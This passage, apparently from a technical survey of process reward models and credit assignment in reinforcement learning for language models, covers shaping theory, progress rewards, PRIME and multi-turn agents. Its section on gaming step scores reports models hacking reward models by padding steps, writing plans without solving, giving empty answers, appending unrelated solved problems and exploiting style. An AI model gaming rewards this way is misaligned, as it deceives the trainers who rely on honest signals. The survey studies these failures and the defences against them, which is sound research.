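| Learned critic | A second large network to store and train | None if it is only a baseline; otherwise depends on its errors | Low if λ is low | A good starting point, and enough data to generalise |
| Fresh continuations | Often dozens of times the text of the original answer | None | High for each step; falls with √K | Earlier states that can be restored |
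| Tree of continuations | Lower, since training reuses the samples | Small, from reusing older samples | Lowest near the root | Restorable states and many answers per problem |
| Shared openings in a group | Almost none | Small, since each answer counts towards its own baseline | High, with few answers per opening | Answers that overlap for long enough |
| Reward model used as critic | Less than a separate critic | Can grow as the model changes | Low | A learned reward with the extra training penalties |

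## Should a step be rewarded for being correct or for making progress?

A step score can measure whether the step is valid, how likely the model is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. As Yuan, Li and colleagues point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), all three are called "process reward". Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged validity, while *Math-Shepherd* estimated the likelihood of success. Yuan and colleagues use the change in that likelihood, which measures progress. When the current model writes the continuations used to estimate the likelihood, a step's progress equals its advantage.

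Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and then writes these five steps.

| Step | Valid | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Corrects the mistake | 1 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Gives the right answer | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | 4 | 3.3 | +0.5 |

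If each step's reward is the chance of success, making and correcting the mistake earns an extra 1.0. Restating the problem is even easier and earns 0.5 each time. A model that restates it ten times and then gives a wrong answer gets 5.0, more than twice the 2.3 it would get for a solution without the mistake. Training would therefore teach the model to add unnecessary steps when it has a good chance of success.

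Rewarding every valid step with 1 also encourages padding. Giving 0 for a valid step and −1 for an invalid one removes that incentive, but then a very short answer is the safest way to avoid penalties.

Progress rewards don't have this problem. Each intermediate chance of success is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always the outcome minus the initial chance. In this example, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, with or without the detour.

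Progress and validity can also conflict, because a valid step can lead to a dead end and a lucky guess can raise the chance of success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step rewards exist to produce more right answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find one. That is reasonable if only the final answer matters. If people also want reasoning they can check, the reward has to depend on whether each step is valid, not only on progress.

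### Adding the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra step rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

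With γ = 1, the extra rewards over an episode of T steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If Φ is 0 for every finished answer, all answers to a prompt lose the same amount, Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. The difference in expected total reward between any two policies therefore stays the same.

The result has several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, and it doesn't change during an episode.
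- It has the same value for every finished answer, including answers that hit the length limit.
- The shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the return.
- The model receives negative changes as well as positive ones. If the algorithm replaced negative progress with 0, the model in the table could earn 0.6 each time it repeated the mistake and the correction.

The true chance of success breaks the second condition because it ends at 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The extra rewards then add up to R − Φ(s₀), which makes the total reward 2R − Φ(s₀), but doubling the outcome reward doesn't change which policy is best.

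Other potentials can change the goal. In PAMT, the translation model of Ye and colleagues, the potential is the log-probability that a frozen model assigns to the reference translation given the reasoning so far. The potential's final value differs between answers, so PAMT gets more reward for reasoning that makes the reference translation likely, on top of its reward for the translation it produces.

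When the algorithm counts all later rewards in full, shaping can reduce noise but otherwise adds nothing to the outcome reward. If finished answers have a potential of 0, the shaping rewards from state s onward add up to −Φ(s). The return-to-go is then R − Φ(s), which is exactly what the algorithm would get by using Φ as a baseline. Shaping can do more if the algorithm gives later rewards less weight, but then the shaping rewards no longer cancel completely.

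### Why advantages are safe and Q-values are not

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a closely related result. Take any policy μ, even a poor one, and use its advantage function as the step reward. The total reward that another policy π then earns on average is

J(π) − J(μ)

where J is the average of the original reward. Since J(μ) is a constant, the policy that maximises this total also maximises the original reward. This is potential-based shaping with μ's value function as the potential.

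The same is not true of μ's Q-values, which measure the chance of success after a step instead of the change in that chance. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The first step is a choice between a left and a right route, and the second determines the reward. The policy μ goes left and always takes the worse second step.

| | Left route | Right route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the better second step | 1 | 2/3 |
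| Reward with μ's second step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum of μ's Q-values, with the better second step | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Sum of μ's advantages, with the better second step | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model trained on the Q-values would go right and earn 2/3 instead of 1. The right route has a higher Q-value at the first step only because μ plays the left route badly. The advantages correct for this at the second step, and their sums match the real rewards.

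In practice the advantages are estimates, and Jia and colleagues' bound on the loss from estimation errors grows in proportion to the number of steps. A small error per step can therefore matter in a long solution.

### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, called the prover. They sample continuations from the prover and train a network, a process advantage verifier, to predict how much each step changes the prover's chance of success. During training, the weight on a step is

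Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where π is the model in training, μ is the prover and α sets the importance of progress. Only the step's own progress counts, and not that of later steps, so the progress terms don't collapse into a baseline.

The prover has to differ from the model. If they are the same, the weight equals (1 + α)A^π(s, a) + V^π(s). The last term is a baseline, so the expected update is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + α.

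A prover that is too strong succeeds whatever the model has just written, and one that is too weak always fails. In both cases, no step appears to make progress. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with provers that make K attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows how much the probability of success differs between two candidate steps under such provers.

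| Chance of success after each step | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 1% and 3% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

On the easier problem, four attempts separate the steps best, and with 32 the difference between them almost disappears. On the harder problem, 32 attempts separate them much better than four. The right prover therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Because measured progress changes with the prover, a step has no single amount of progress. Zhang argues more generally that different continuation policies define different quantities, and that people should not group them all under "credit".

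Separating the steps is not enough, because the prover could prefer the wrong ones. For a small update, Setlur and colleagues derive a lower bound on the model's improvement that is proportional to

Var[A^μ] + E[A^μ A^π]

averaged over the steps that the model might write. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes between steps. The other term is positive when prover and model tend to agree on which steps are good, and negative when they disagree. (The paper's final formula has a minus sign between the terms, but the derivation leads to a plus.)

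Jia and colleagues' example shows how a prover that disagrees with the model can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose the model has learned the better second steps, so its own Q-values are 1 for going left and 2/3 for going right. The prover's advantages for the same choices are 0 and 1/2. If α is greater than 2/3, the combined weight favours going right, even though going left is better. The proof that any policy's advantage is a safe reward doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the model maximises the sum of advantages over the whole episode. Setlur and colleagues' formula leaves out the later advantages, so it gives more information about each step but loses the guarantee.

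### Did progress rewards help?

Setlur and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task in which a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. With exact advantages from one of these, the model reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective.

They then trained Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Progress rewards beat outcome rewards by more than 7 percentage points for both models and needed about a sixth of the training iterations to reach the same accuracy. The iteration count excludes the continuations they sampled beforehand to train the verifier.

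The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The models being trained surpassed it within a few updates, but the progress estimates based on it remained useful.

The gains also held when the models had many attempts at each problem. After training with outcome rewards, the smaller model was less likely to solve a problem in 64 or more attempts than it had been before reinforcement learning. With progress rewards, its success rate was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards at every number of attempts up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a wrong answer, but a progress reward can still raise the probability of the good steps.

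When the model was trained with the prover's Q-values instead of its advantages, it learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step gets a high score because the prover can still solve the problem afterwards, even though the step contributes nothing. When asked how many ways a club of 25 can choose a committee of four, the model wrote down the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

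The lingering problem from the start of the section does not fully explain this failure, because Q-values and advantages differ only by a baseline in Setlur and colleagues' formula and would produce the same update with unlimited samples. They attribute the difference in results to noise, which advantages reduce by giving such empty steps a reward near zero.

### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

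By Yuan and colleagues' estimate, collecting labels as in *Math-Shepherd* takes about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. Their alternative, implicit process rewards, is to train only an outcome reward model, but to build it in such a way that token scores come out automatically. (*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for PRMs trained without step labels.)

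The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ. Its score for a complete answer y is

r(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π_ref is a frozen language model and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of right answers and lowers the score of wrong ones. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the score is too. If π_φ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and π_ref gives it 0.3, the token's reward is β log 2, or about 0.035 with β = 0.05, the setting that Yuan and colleagues used.

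To see why these rewards might measure progress, add them up to a certain point in the answer and call the running total q. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ]

where E is the average over the ways in which π_ref would finish the answer. The proof is short. The quantity inside the average is just the ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging it over π_ref's continuations replaces π_ref's probability for each continuation with π_φ's. Those probabilities add up to 1, which leaves only the ratio for the text so far.

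The running total is therefore a kind of average of the scores that the finished answer might get, weighted towards the high scores, and each token's reward is the change in that total. With β = 0.05, two equally likely continuations with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 give 0.066, whereas their ordinary average is 0. A very large β gives the ordinary average, like a soft label in *Math-Shepherd*, and a β close to 0 gives the highest score, like a hard label.

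This identity holds for any two language models, trained or untrained, so it doesn't show that the token rewards are accurate. It only makes them consistent with the reward model's scores for complete answers. If those scores are wrong for many possible continuations, the token rewards will be wrong too.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, implicit reward models were better at choosing among sampled answers than the team's reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. Adding step labels to the training data did not improve the implicit models further. These tests did not involve reinforcement learning.

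### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a method for training a language model with implicit rewards. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, so all token rewards are initially 0. In each round, the language model writes four answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the results are used to update both models. Because the reward model needs no step labels, it can keep learning from the language model's latest answers, which makes reward hacking harder.

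Each token's advantage is the sum of two parts. One is the RLOO advantage of the whole answer, based on the program's check. The other is the return-to-go of the token rewards, after subtracting a baseline from each.

Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate worked solutions. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
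|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.8% |
| Outcome rewards only, 240 steps | 36.9% |
| PRIME, 240 steps | 41.0% |
| PRIME, 592 steps | 43.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points is the difference between the first and last rows. Outcome rewards alone gained 8.1 points in 240 steps, so most of the gain doesn't come from the token rewards. PRIME was 4.1 points ahead after the same number of steps, and it needed only 40% as many steps to match the outcome-only run's training reward. When Cui and colleagues added the token rewards to other algorithms, the gains were 1.7 points for GRPO, 1.8 for a plain policy gradient and 3.6 for PPO.

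Updating the reward model during training was important. A frozen one became less accurate as training changed the language model, while updated ones became more accurate. Training the reward model on 500,000 extra examples beforehand gave worse results than starting with a plain copy of the language model. Cui and colleagues suspect that the copy was better suited to the language model's own answers.

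They also ran PRIME on models that had not first learned from worked solutions. These improved very quickly but levelled off after about 50 training steps, possibly because their answers had become less varied.

Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value models. With a plain policy gradient, the implicit scores raised the average from 36.0% to 37.8% when used as rewards, but only to 36.6% when used as a baseline. Let q be the running total of the scores before a token and q_T the total for the whole answer. Used as a baseline, the scores give the token a weight of R − q. Used as rewards, they give it R + q_T − q. These weights differ only by q_T, which is the same for every token in the answer. The 1.2-point gap therefore comes from adding a learned outcome score and is not evidence about finer credit assignment.

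### Do step rewards contain information that outcomes lack?

If a model trained on outcomes can score steps, it may not be necessary to collect step data. Jia and colleagues study this for a fixed set of recorded episodes, where every step has a true reward but the data include only each episode's total. They use least squares to find the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They then use that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and run any algorithm designed for step data.

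With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward function misjudges the average reward of a policy π by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √( C log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

The terms have the following meanings:

- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- n is the number of recorded episodes.
- |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. It appears inside a logarithm, so even a very large set is affordable.
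- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the recorded episodes do. If π takes an action in 20% of episodes and the data contain it in 2%, C is at least 10.

C concerns single steps and not whole episodes, which is surprising because a learned reward function could overrate an early step, underrate a later one by the same amount, and still get the total right. But many episodes with different beginnings and endings can pass through the same state in the middle. If the errors cancel for all combinations, every beginning that leads to that state must have nearly the same error, and so must every ending. The reward function's total error will then also be small for a new policy that recombines them.

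Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. They suggest that any performance gap between the two in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

### What the theorem demands in practice

A polynomial factor can be very large. For a fixed error, the bound requires the number of episodes n to grow with H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the required episodes by 1,000. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be lower. But the earlier ten-choice example, in which exact step advantages reduced the number of episodes from nine to one, also fits within a polynomial factor. Step rewards could therefore eliminate most of the episodes needed for training without contradicting the theorem.

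Coverage is an even bigger problem for text. The argument relies on different episodes passing through the same state, as when a robot reaches one position by many paths. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, so two answers that have diverged can never reach the same state again. The coverage of the last step is therefore the coverage of the entire answer, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for token-by-token training. If a policy is twice as likely as the recorded data to take each step of a particular solution, the ratio of their probabilities is about 1,000 after 10 steps and 10³⁰ after 100. Step data have the same problem, since the known guarantees for them also depend on C. The comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but neither guarantee is much use when C is that large.

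The set of candidate reward functions must also contain the true one, a condition called realisability. Nobody can verify this for a neural network trained on mathematics or code. The theorem covers only recorded data, and Jia and colleagues leave the online case to future work. GRPO and PRIME generate new answers throughout training, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, but human judgements of validity don't. A solution that contains a false step but reaches the right answer gets an outcome reward of 1, the same as a sound solution, so no amount of such outcome data can be used to identify the false step.

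## How do models learn to game step scores?

A program that checks a final answer is hard to fool, because the model gets the reward only by producing the right answer, even if by luck. A PRM gives the model more ways to game the reward, because a ten-step solution has ten scores, and the model can raise any of them or change how many there are. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that every component added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit.

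Each score is also a prediction from text. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reward models have several biases because they process only the surface of the text and cannot verify the reasoning behind it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) gave two PRMs solutions without the problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by only 0.07 for one PRM and 0.20 for the other.

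Finally, training moves the model's answers away from those the PRM learned from. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives the top score to a pattern that occurs in one answer in 1,000. The error hardly affects the PRM's measured accuracy. But if each round of training uses 512 answers, the pattern turns up about every second round, and each time the high score makes it more likely. The pattern may soon appear in most of the model's answers.

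*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model on exact step scores and on deliberately degraded ones, and found that the model exploited a verifier only where it gave too high a score to something the model was able to do. With exact scores, the model's true performance on unseen tasks rose from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 rounds. With a degraded verifier whose scores were more than 0.3 too low on average, it still reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs.

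### Crediting the sum or the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of the hacking on the usual practice of summing step scores. They trained a PRM on PRM800K that scored 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, slightly better than the earlier PRM trained on the same data. They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, weighting each step by the sum of the scores from that step onwards. Training collapsed in round 25. By round 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

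The model had learned to write plans without solving the problems. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps with headings. The last step said to add up the results, but the model never put in any numbers.

Suppose a solution has two planning steps followed by a miscalculation and a wrong answer, and the PRM can give negative scores, as this one does.

| | Plan | More planning | Miscalculation | Wrong answer |
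|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Sum from this step onwards | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Minimum-form credit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the sum, both planning steps get positive weights even though the solution fails, while the attempt to calculate gets a negative one. Over many problems, the model learns to plan more and calculate less.

The bottom row shows the alternative, a method called PURE. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. Every step that led to the mistake becomes less likely, much as it would with an outcome reward. Padding also no longer helps, because another planning step worth 0.9 would add 0.9 to the sum but leave the minimum unchanged.

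PURE needs little new code. It multiplies each score r by a weight, which is e^(−r/T) divided by the sum of e^(−r/T) over all the steps. It then adds up the weighted scores from the last step backwards, as usual. With T = 0.1, as Cheng and colleagues used, the weighted scores in the example are about 0, 0, −0.49 and −0.002, and their running sums nearly match the bottom row.

With minimum-form credit and no checked answers, the model averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. It also needed about 30% as many rounds to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. These scores come from the best version saved during training, but the run later failed in round 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The same happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

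This could happen because an extra step can lower the minimum score but never raise it. If the model in the example stops after its two planning steps, the minimum is 0.8. That is higher than the minimum for the failed solution, and higher than the minimum for a completely correct solution whose lowest-scoring step gets 0.7.

### Stopping before anything can go wrong

After the late failure, the model's answers were either empty or just phrases such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. A harmless opening therefore gets a high score even if it is the whole answer.

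Tiwari and colleagues saw the same failure with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is good at finding errors. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using the lowest step score as the only reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 rounds, and accuracy dropped to 0%. The model answered every problem with one sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step.

Qwen's PRM had looked robust in an earlier test, in which the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a smaller PRM from another developer, Skywork, the best string raised the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. For Qwen's PRM, the 100-token string slightly lowered the average score. Reinforcement learning did raise the scores from Qwen's PRM, because the model being trained could leave out the flawed reasoning altogether.

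Gadetsky and colleagues saw a milder version when they tested their unsupervised PRM, which learns without human labels or reference answers. They reran PURE with this PRM and with one of the same design trained on human labels. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the human-labelled PRM alone, the model was giving empty or meaningless replies by about round 30. With the unsupervised PRM, hacking began around round 100, and the model wrote one correct opening step and then stopped. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it only split the equation into its two cases, and this response received a score of 0.99.

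On two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, training with the unsupervised PRM ran for all 532 rounds without visible hacking. Training with the human-labelled PRM lasted fewer than 50 rounds on the larger model. To find the cause, the researchers trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning, using labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The empty answers disappeared, but the model instead wrote its entire solution as one long step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend mostly on the labels, not on how the PRM learns from them.

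### Changing the number of steps

Rahman and colleagues tried several ways of turning verdicts on individual steps into rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model exploited three of them by changing the number of steps it used.

The first reward was 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, plus 0.6 if the PRM judged the whole solution correct. A failed solution with two bad steps out of 19 earns 0.4 × 17/19 = 0.36. If the model split the good steps until there were 39 steps in total, the same solution would earn 0.38. When all the answers in a group get the same overall verdict, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies such small differences. Between rounds 80 and 270, the model's solution to a problem about number bases grew from 19 steps to 39. Both versions reached the right answer, but the later one spread a simple conversion over many more steps.

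The second method kept a step's GRPO advantage only when it matched the PRM's judgment of that step. This stopped training from penalizing correct steps in failed answers and reinforcing incorrect steps in successful ones. But step counts rose again, because the PRM detected few of the errors in long solutions. Under the method's formula, a long failed answer receives no penalty if the PRM detects no errors in it.

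The third method gave each step a score of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the answer, then normalised the scores across the group. Suppose a group has two perfect answers, one written as a single step and the other as ten. The single step scores 1 and each of the ten scores 0.1, so the mean across all eleven steps is 0.18. After subtracting the mean, the single step has +0.82, while the ten steps add up to −0.82. The model therefore learned to put its whole solution into one step.

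Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average score for every step. Their model stopped writing the blank lines that separated its steps. They solved this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by a fixed maximum length, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

Penalties can also create the problem. In *ExpRL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with process rewards and a length penalty came to write many answers with one step marker or none. A run without the penalty kept a wide range of step counts, but it used a different version of the model, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the penalty was responsible.

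### Writing what the scorer favours

Other models kept writing full answers but made them look better than they were. In a second run, Tiwari and colleagues rewarded their small model with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%. (The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which combines the results of the two runs.)

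They then had the model's answers to unseen problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards, but rewording the trained model's answers lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since nearly all the answers during training were wrong.

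Before any training, rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only about 0.02 on average. The two PRMs differ in size, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But they are consistent with the idea that a PRM can be insensitive to style in ordinary text and still have stylistic weaknesses that a model will learn to exploit during training.

The experiment was small, and 3–4% on the AIME is about one problem. The model could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so there was very little correct reasoning to reinforce, and the PRM was the only source of reward. The runs show how far a PRM's score can diverge from accuracy, but not how likely this is with a stronger model or when some of the reward comes from checking answers.

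Rahman and colleagues saw a cruder trick when they rewarded a model with their PRM's overall verdict. Asked how many minutes a walk would take, the model answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added an unrelated matrix problem, solved it correctly, and received the full reward of 1.0. Within 50 to 100 rounds, nearly every answer earned the maximum reward, while accuracy on real problems was close to zero. A reward model that judged only whole answers also failed, though not until round 400, so the trick exploits learned reward models in general, not only step scores.

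### Adding checked answers

The most direct defence is to add a reward that doesn't depend on the PRM. Cheng and colleagues added a reward for matching the reference answer on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. With minimum-form credit, training stayed stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the lead over the PRM alone came from one set of 40 competition problems, on which the run with both rewards scored 82.5% and the PRM-only run scored 60%. Across the other four benchmarks, the two runs differed by less than a point, so the evidence that the added reward improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it keeps training stable.

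Training can still collapse when answers are checked. The version that summed step scores did so in round 25. In another run, the researchers kept minimum-form credit but doubled the process rewards. In round 361, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed four rounds later. Withholding the reward from answers that a program recognised as repetitive did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

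Gadetsky and colleagues tested this independently, with three runs per setting. All three models learned to hack the human-labelled PRM, despite minimum-form credit and checked answers for 10% of the data. In one case, the hacking began earlier with the checked answers than without them. Their results were worse than Cheng's, possibly because they used a different PRM.

### Letting the outcome decide when the PRM counts

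*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the outcome reward and the PRM's scores in separate cases. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the model trains on the outcome reward alone, as in GRPO. It trains on the PRM's scores only when every answer in the group is wrong, because the outcome reward then gives GRPO no training signal. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's sampled answers were all wrong for 46% of the MATH prompts.

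When the PRM is used, each token's weight is the sum of the step scores from that token's step onwards, normalised within the group. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy over six benchmarks, with and without this gate. Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%.

| How training used the PRM scores | PRM on every prompt | PRM only when all answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per answer | 10.0% | 26.7% |
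| Summed from each step onwards | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate helped both methods. Adding the outcome reward to every step without a gate gave no consistent improvement. The paper's headline gains over GRPO, about 20% and 12% for its two models, are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gains were 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

VeriGate's training did not collapse, even though it sums step scores, the practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for hacking. Agrawal and colleagues partly credit the normalisation, but the gate is a more likely explanation, since accuracy fell clearly without it. They prove that the normalisation cancels the effect of any trick that shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a prompt in the same way, but ordinary GRPO also has this property when a PRM supplies its reward. The proof also does not cover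 a trick that raises every step's score by the same amount, because the sum for a step with nine more to follow rises ten times as much as the sum for the last step.

The gate also relies on the PRM for the hardest prompts, which is a weakness because Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder problem sets. They also scored answers with a second PRM that wasn't used in training. Training on one combined PRM reward produced answers that averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and only 0.03 on the second, a clear sign of hacking. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Yet the two methods had almost the same share of right answers, 1.7% and 1.6%.

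A gate can also work the other way round, giving a bonus only to answers that pass the check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports a test of this outside mathematics, with a bonus for text to which a reference model assigns high probability. Average answer length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the answers became repetitive, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The gate ensured that answers met the checkable requirements, but it did not protect qualities that the check didn't cover.

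### Format rules and updated PRMs

Simple rules can block specific tricks. Rahman and colleagues rewarded only responses with exactly one final answer and nothing after it. This removed the benefit of appending solved problems, and training on the PRM's verdict no longer collapsed. They also recommend penalties on the number of steps, mainly because step counts grew out of control in runs without them. The *ExpRL* result suggests that a badly chosen penalty can cause a different collapse.

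Updating the PRM during training lets it adapt as the model's answers change. PRIME does this, and the updates kept its reward model accurate, but they require answers that have been checked for correctness. Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both leave this joint training to future work, so their experiments don't show whether it would have prevented the hacking they observed.

### What the failures share

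In many of these cases, the PRM was right about the text it scored, but its scores did not measure whether the whole answer solved the problem. The sentence announcing a solution contains no error, the extra steps in the padded solution are mostly valid, and the appended matrix problem is solved correctly. Most of the defences reintroduce a check of the final answer in some form, because that check measures whether the problem was solved. These defences are therefore least available on tasks whose results no program can check, which is where people would most like to use a PRM. The unsupervised PRM's two runs without hacking suggest that training without checked answers can work, but a third model hacked the same PRM.

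Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and from models with at most 7 billion parameters trained for a few hundred rounds. Rahman and colleagues tested their format rules on one 7-billion-parameter model. The comparisons with and without VeriGate's gate used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Minimum-form credit has been tested the most, by two separate teams on three models. It delayed hacking more reliably than it prevented it.

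## What changes when the model acts over many turns?

An agent gets a reply from its environment after each response, whereas a model writing a single answer gets no outside input between steps. These replies affect both the rewards the agent can receive and the advantages that training can estimate.

### One coding episode

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to resolve reported issues in Python projects. Each episode begins with the text of an issue report. The model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search for a function's name, and a sandbox with an isolated copy of the project runs the command and returns the output. The model reads the output, opens a file, edits a few lines, runs the code, reads the error message and tries again, until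 it issues a "submit" command. The episode earns a reward of 1 if the final code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty if it took too many turns.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, with whole turns as its time steps:

- The state is everything in the sandbox, including files and running processes. The agent can't see it directly.
- The action is one complete response, with its reasoning and its command.
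- The observation is whatever the command prints.
- The history is the list of all actions and observations so far, and the model chooses its next action from this alone.

A turn's advantage is defined as before, except that the averages now cover the environment's possible replies as well as the model's later responses. An algorithm can assign the turn's advantage to every token in the response, but this doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

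Training applies only to the tokens the model wrote. The probability of an episode also includes the environment's probabilities for its replies, but these don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, as Lambert's derivation shows. In practice, the replies stay in the text the model reads, but their tokens get a weight of 0. Without this zero weight, a successful episode would also train the model to predict the error messages it received.

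Because the state is hidden, a turn can be valuable for the information it reveals, even if it changes nothing. Suppose the sandbox has one of two versions of a library, each equally likely, and each possible fix works with only one of them. Guessing succeeds half the time, while checking the version first succeeds 95% of the time. If the model checks in half of its episodes, its average success rate is 72.5%, so checking has an advantage of +0.225 and guessing has −0.225. A reward for progress on the code would be zero for the check, because checking doesn't change the code.

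Blame for a failure is also harder to assign when the agent can't see the full state of its environment. Zhang distinguishes a bad decision from a reasonable one that failed because the agent lacked information, and notes that most current methods treat the two alike.

### How long is an episode?

The first three rows of the table show typical ranges from Zhang's survey. The other rows show medians that *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) measured for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three sets of demanding tasks.

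| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web research | 27.5 | 71,000 |
| Work in a computer terminal | 69 | 81,000 |
| Changes to a software project | 103.5 | 124,000 |

The measured token counts are estimates based on all the visible text, some of which comes from the environment.

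The number of turns depends on the model as well as the task. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found medians of 39 to 42 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 for a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family. When the researchers removed the planning component from the agent's software, the smaller model usually stopped without editing anything, and its median fell to 5 turns, while the larger model's median rose to 108.

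Some episodes are far longer. In *WeaveBench* (2026), tasks that mix graphical programs with typed commands took a median of 76 tool calls, with a range of 14 to 471. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps giving feedback on the code, one of the longest runs took over 1,000 agent steps.

A shared reward can add extra noise, and having more turns can also delay the result of a decision. If an agent settles on the wrong cause of a bug at turn 3, the mistake may not show up in the tests until turn 100.

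### When the reply involves luck

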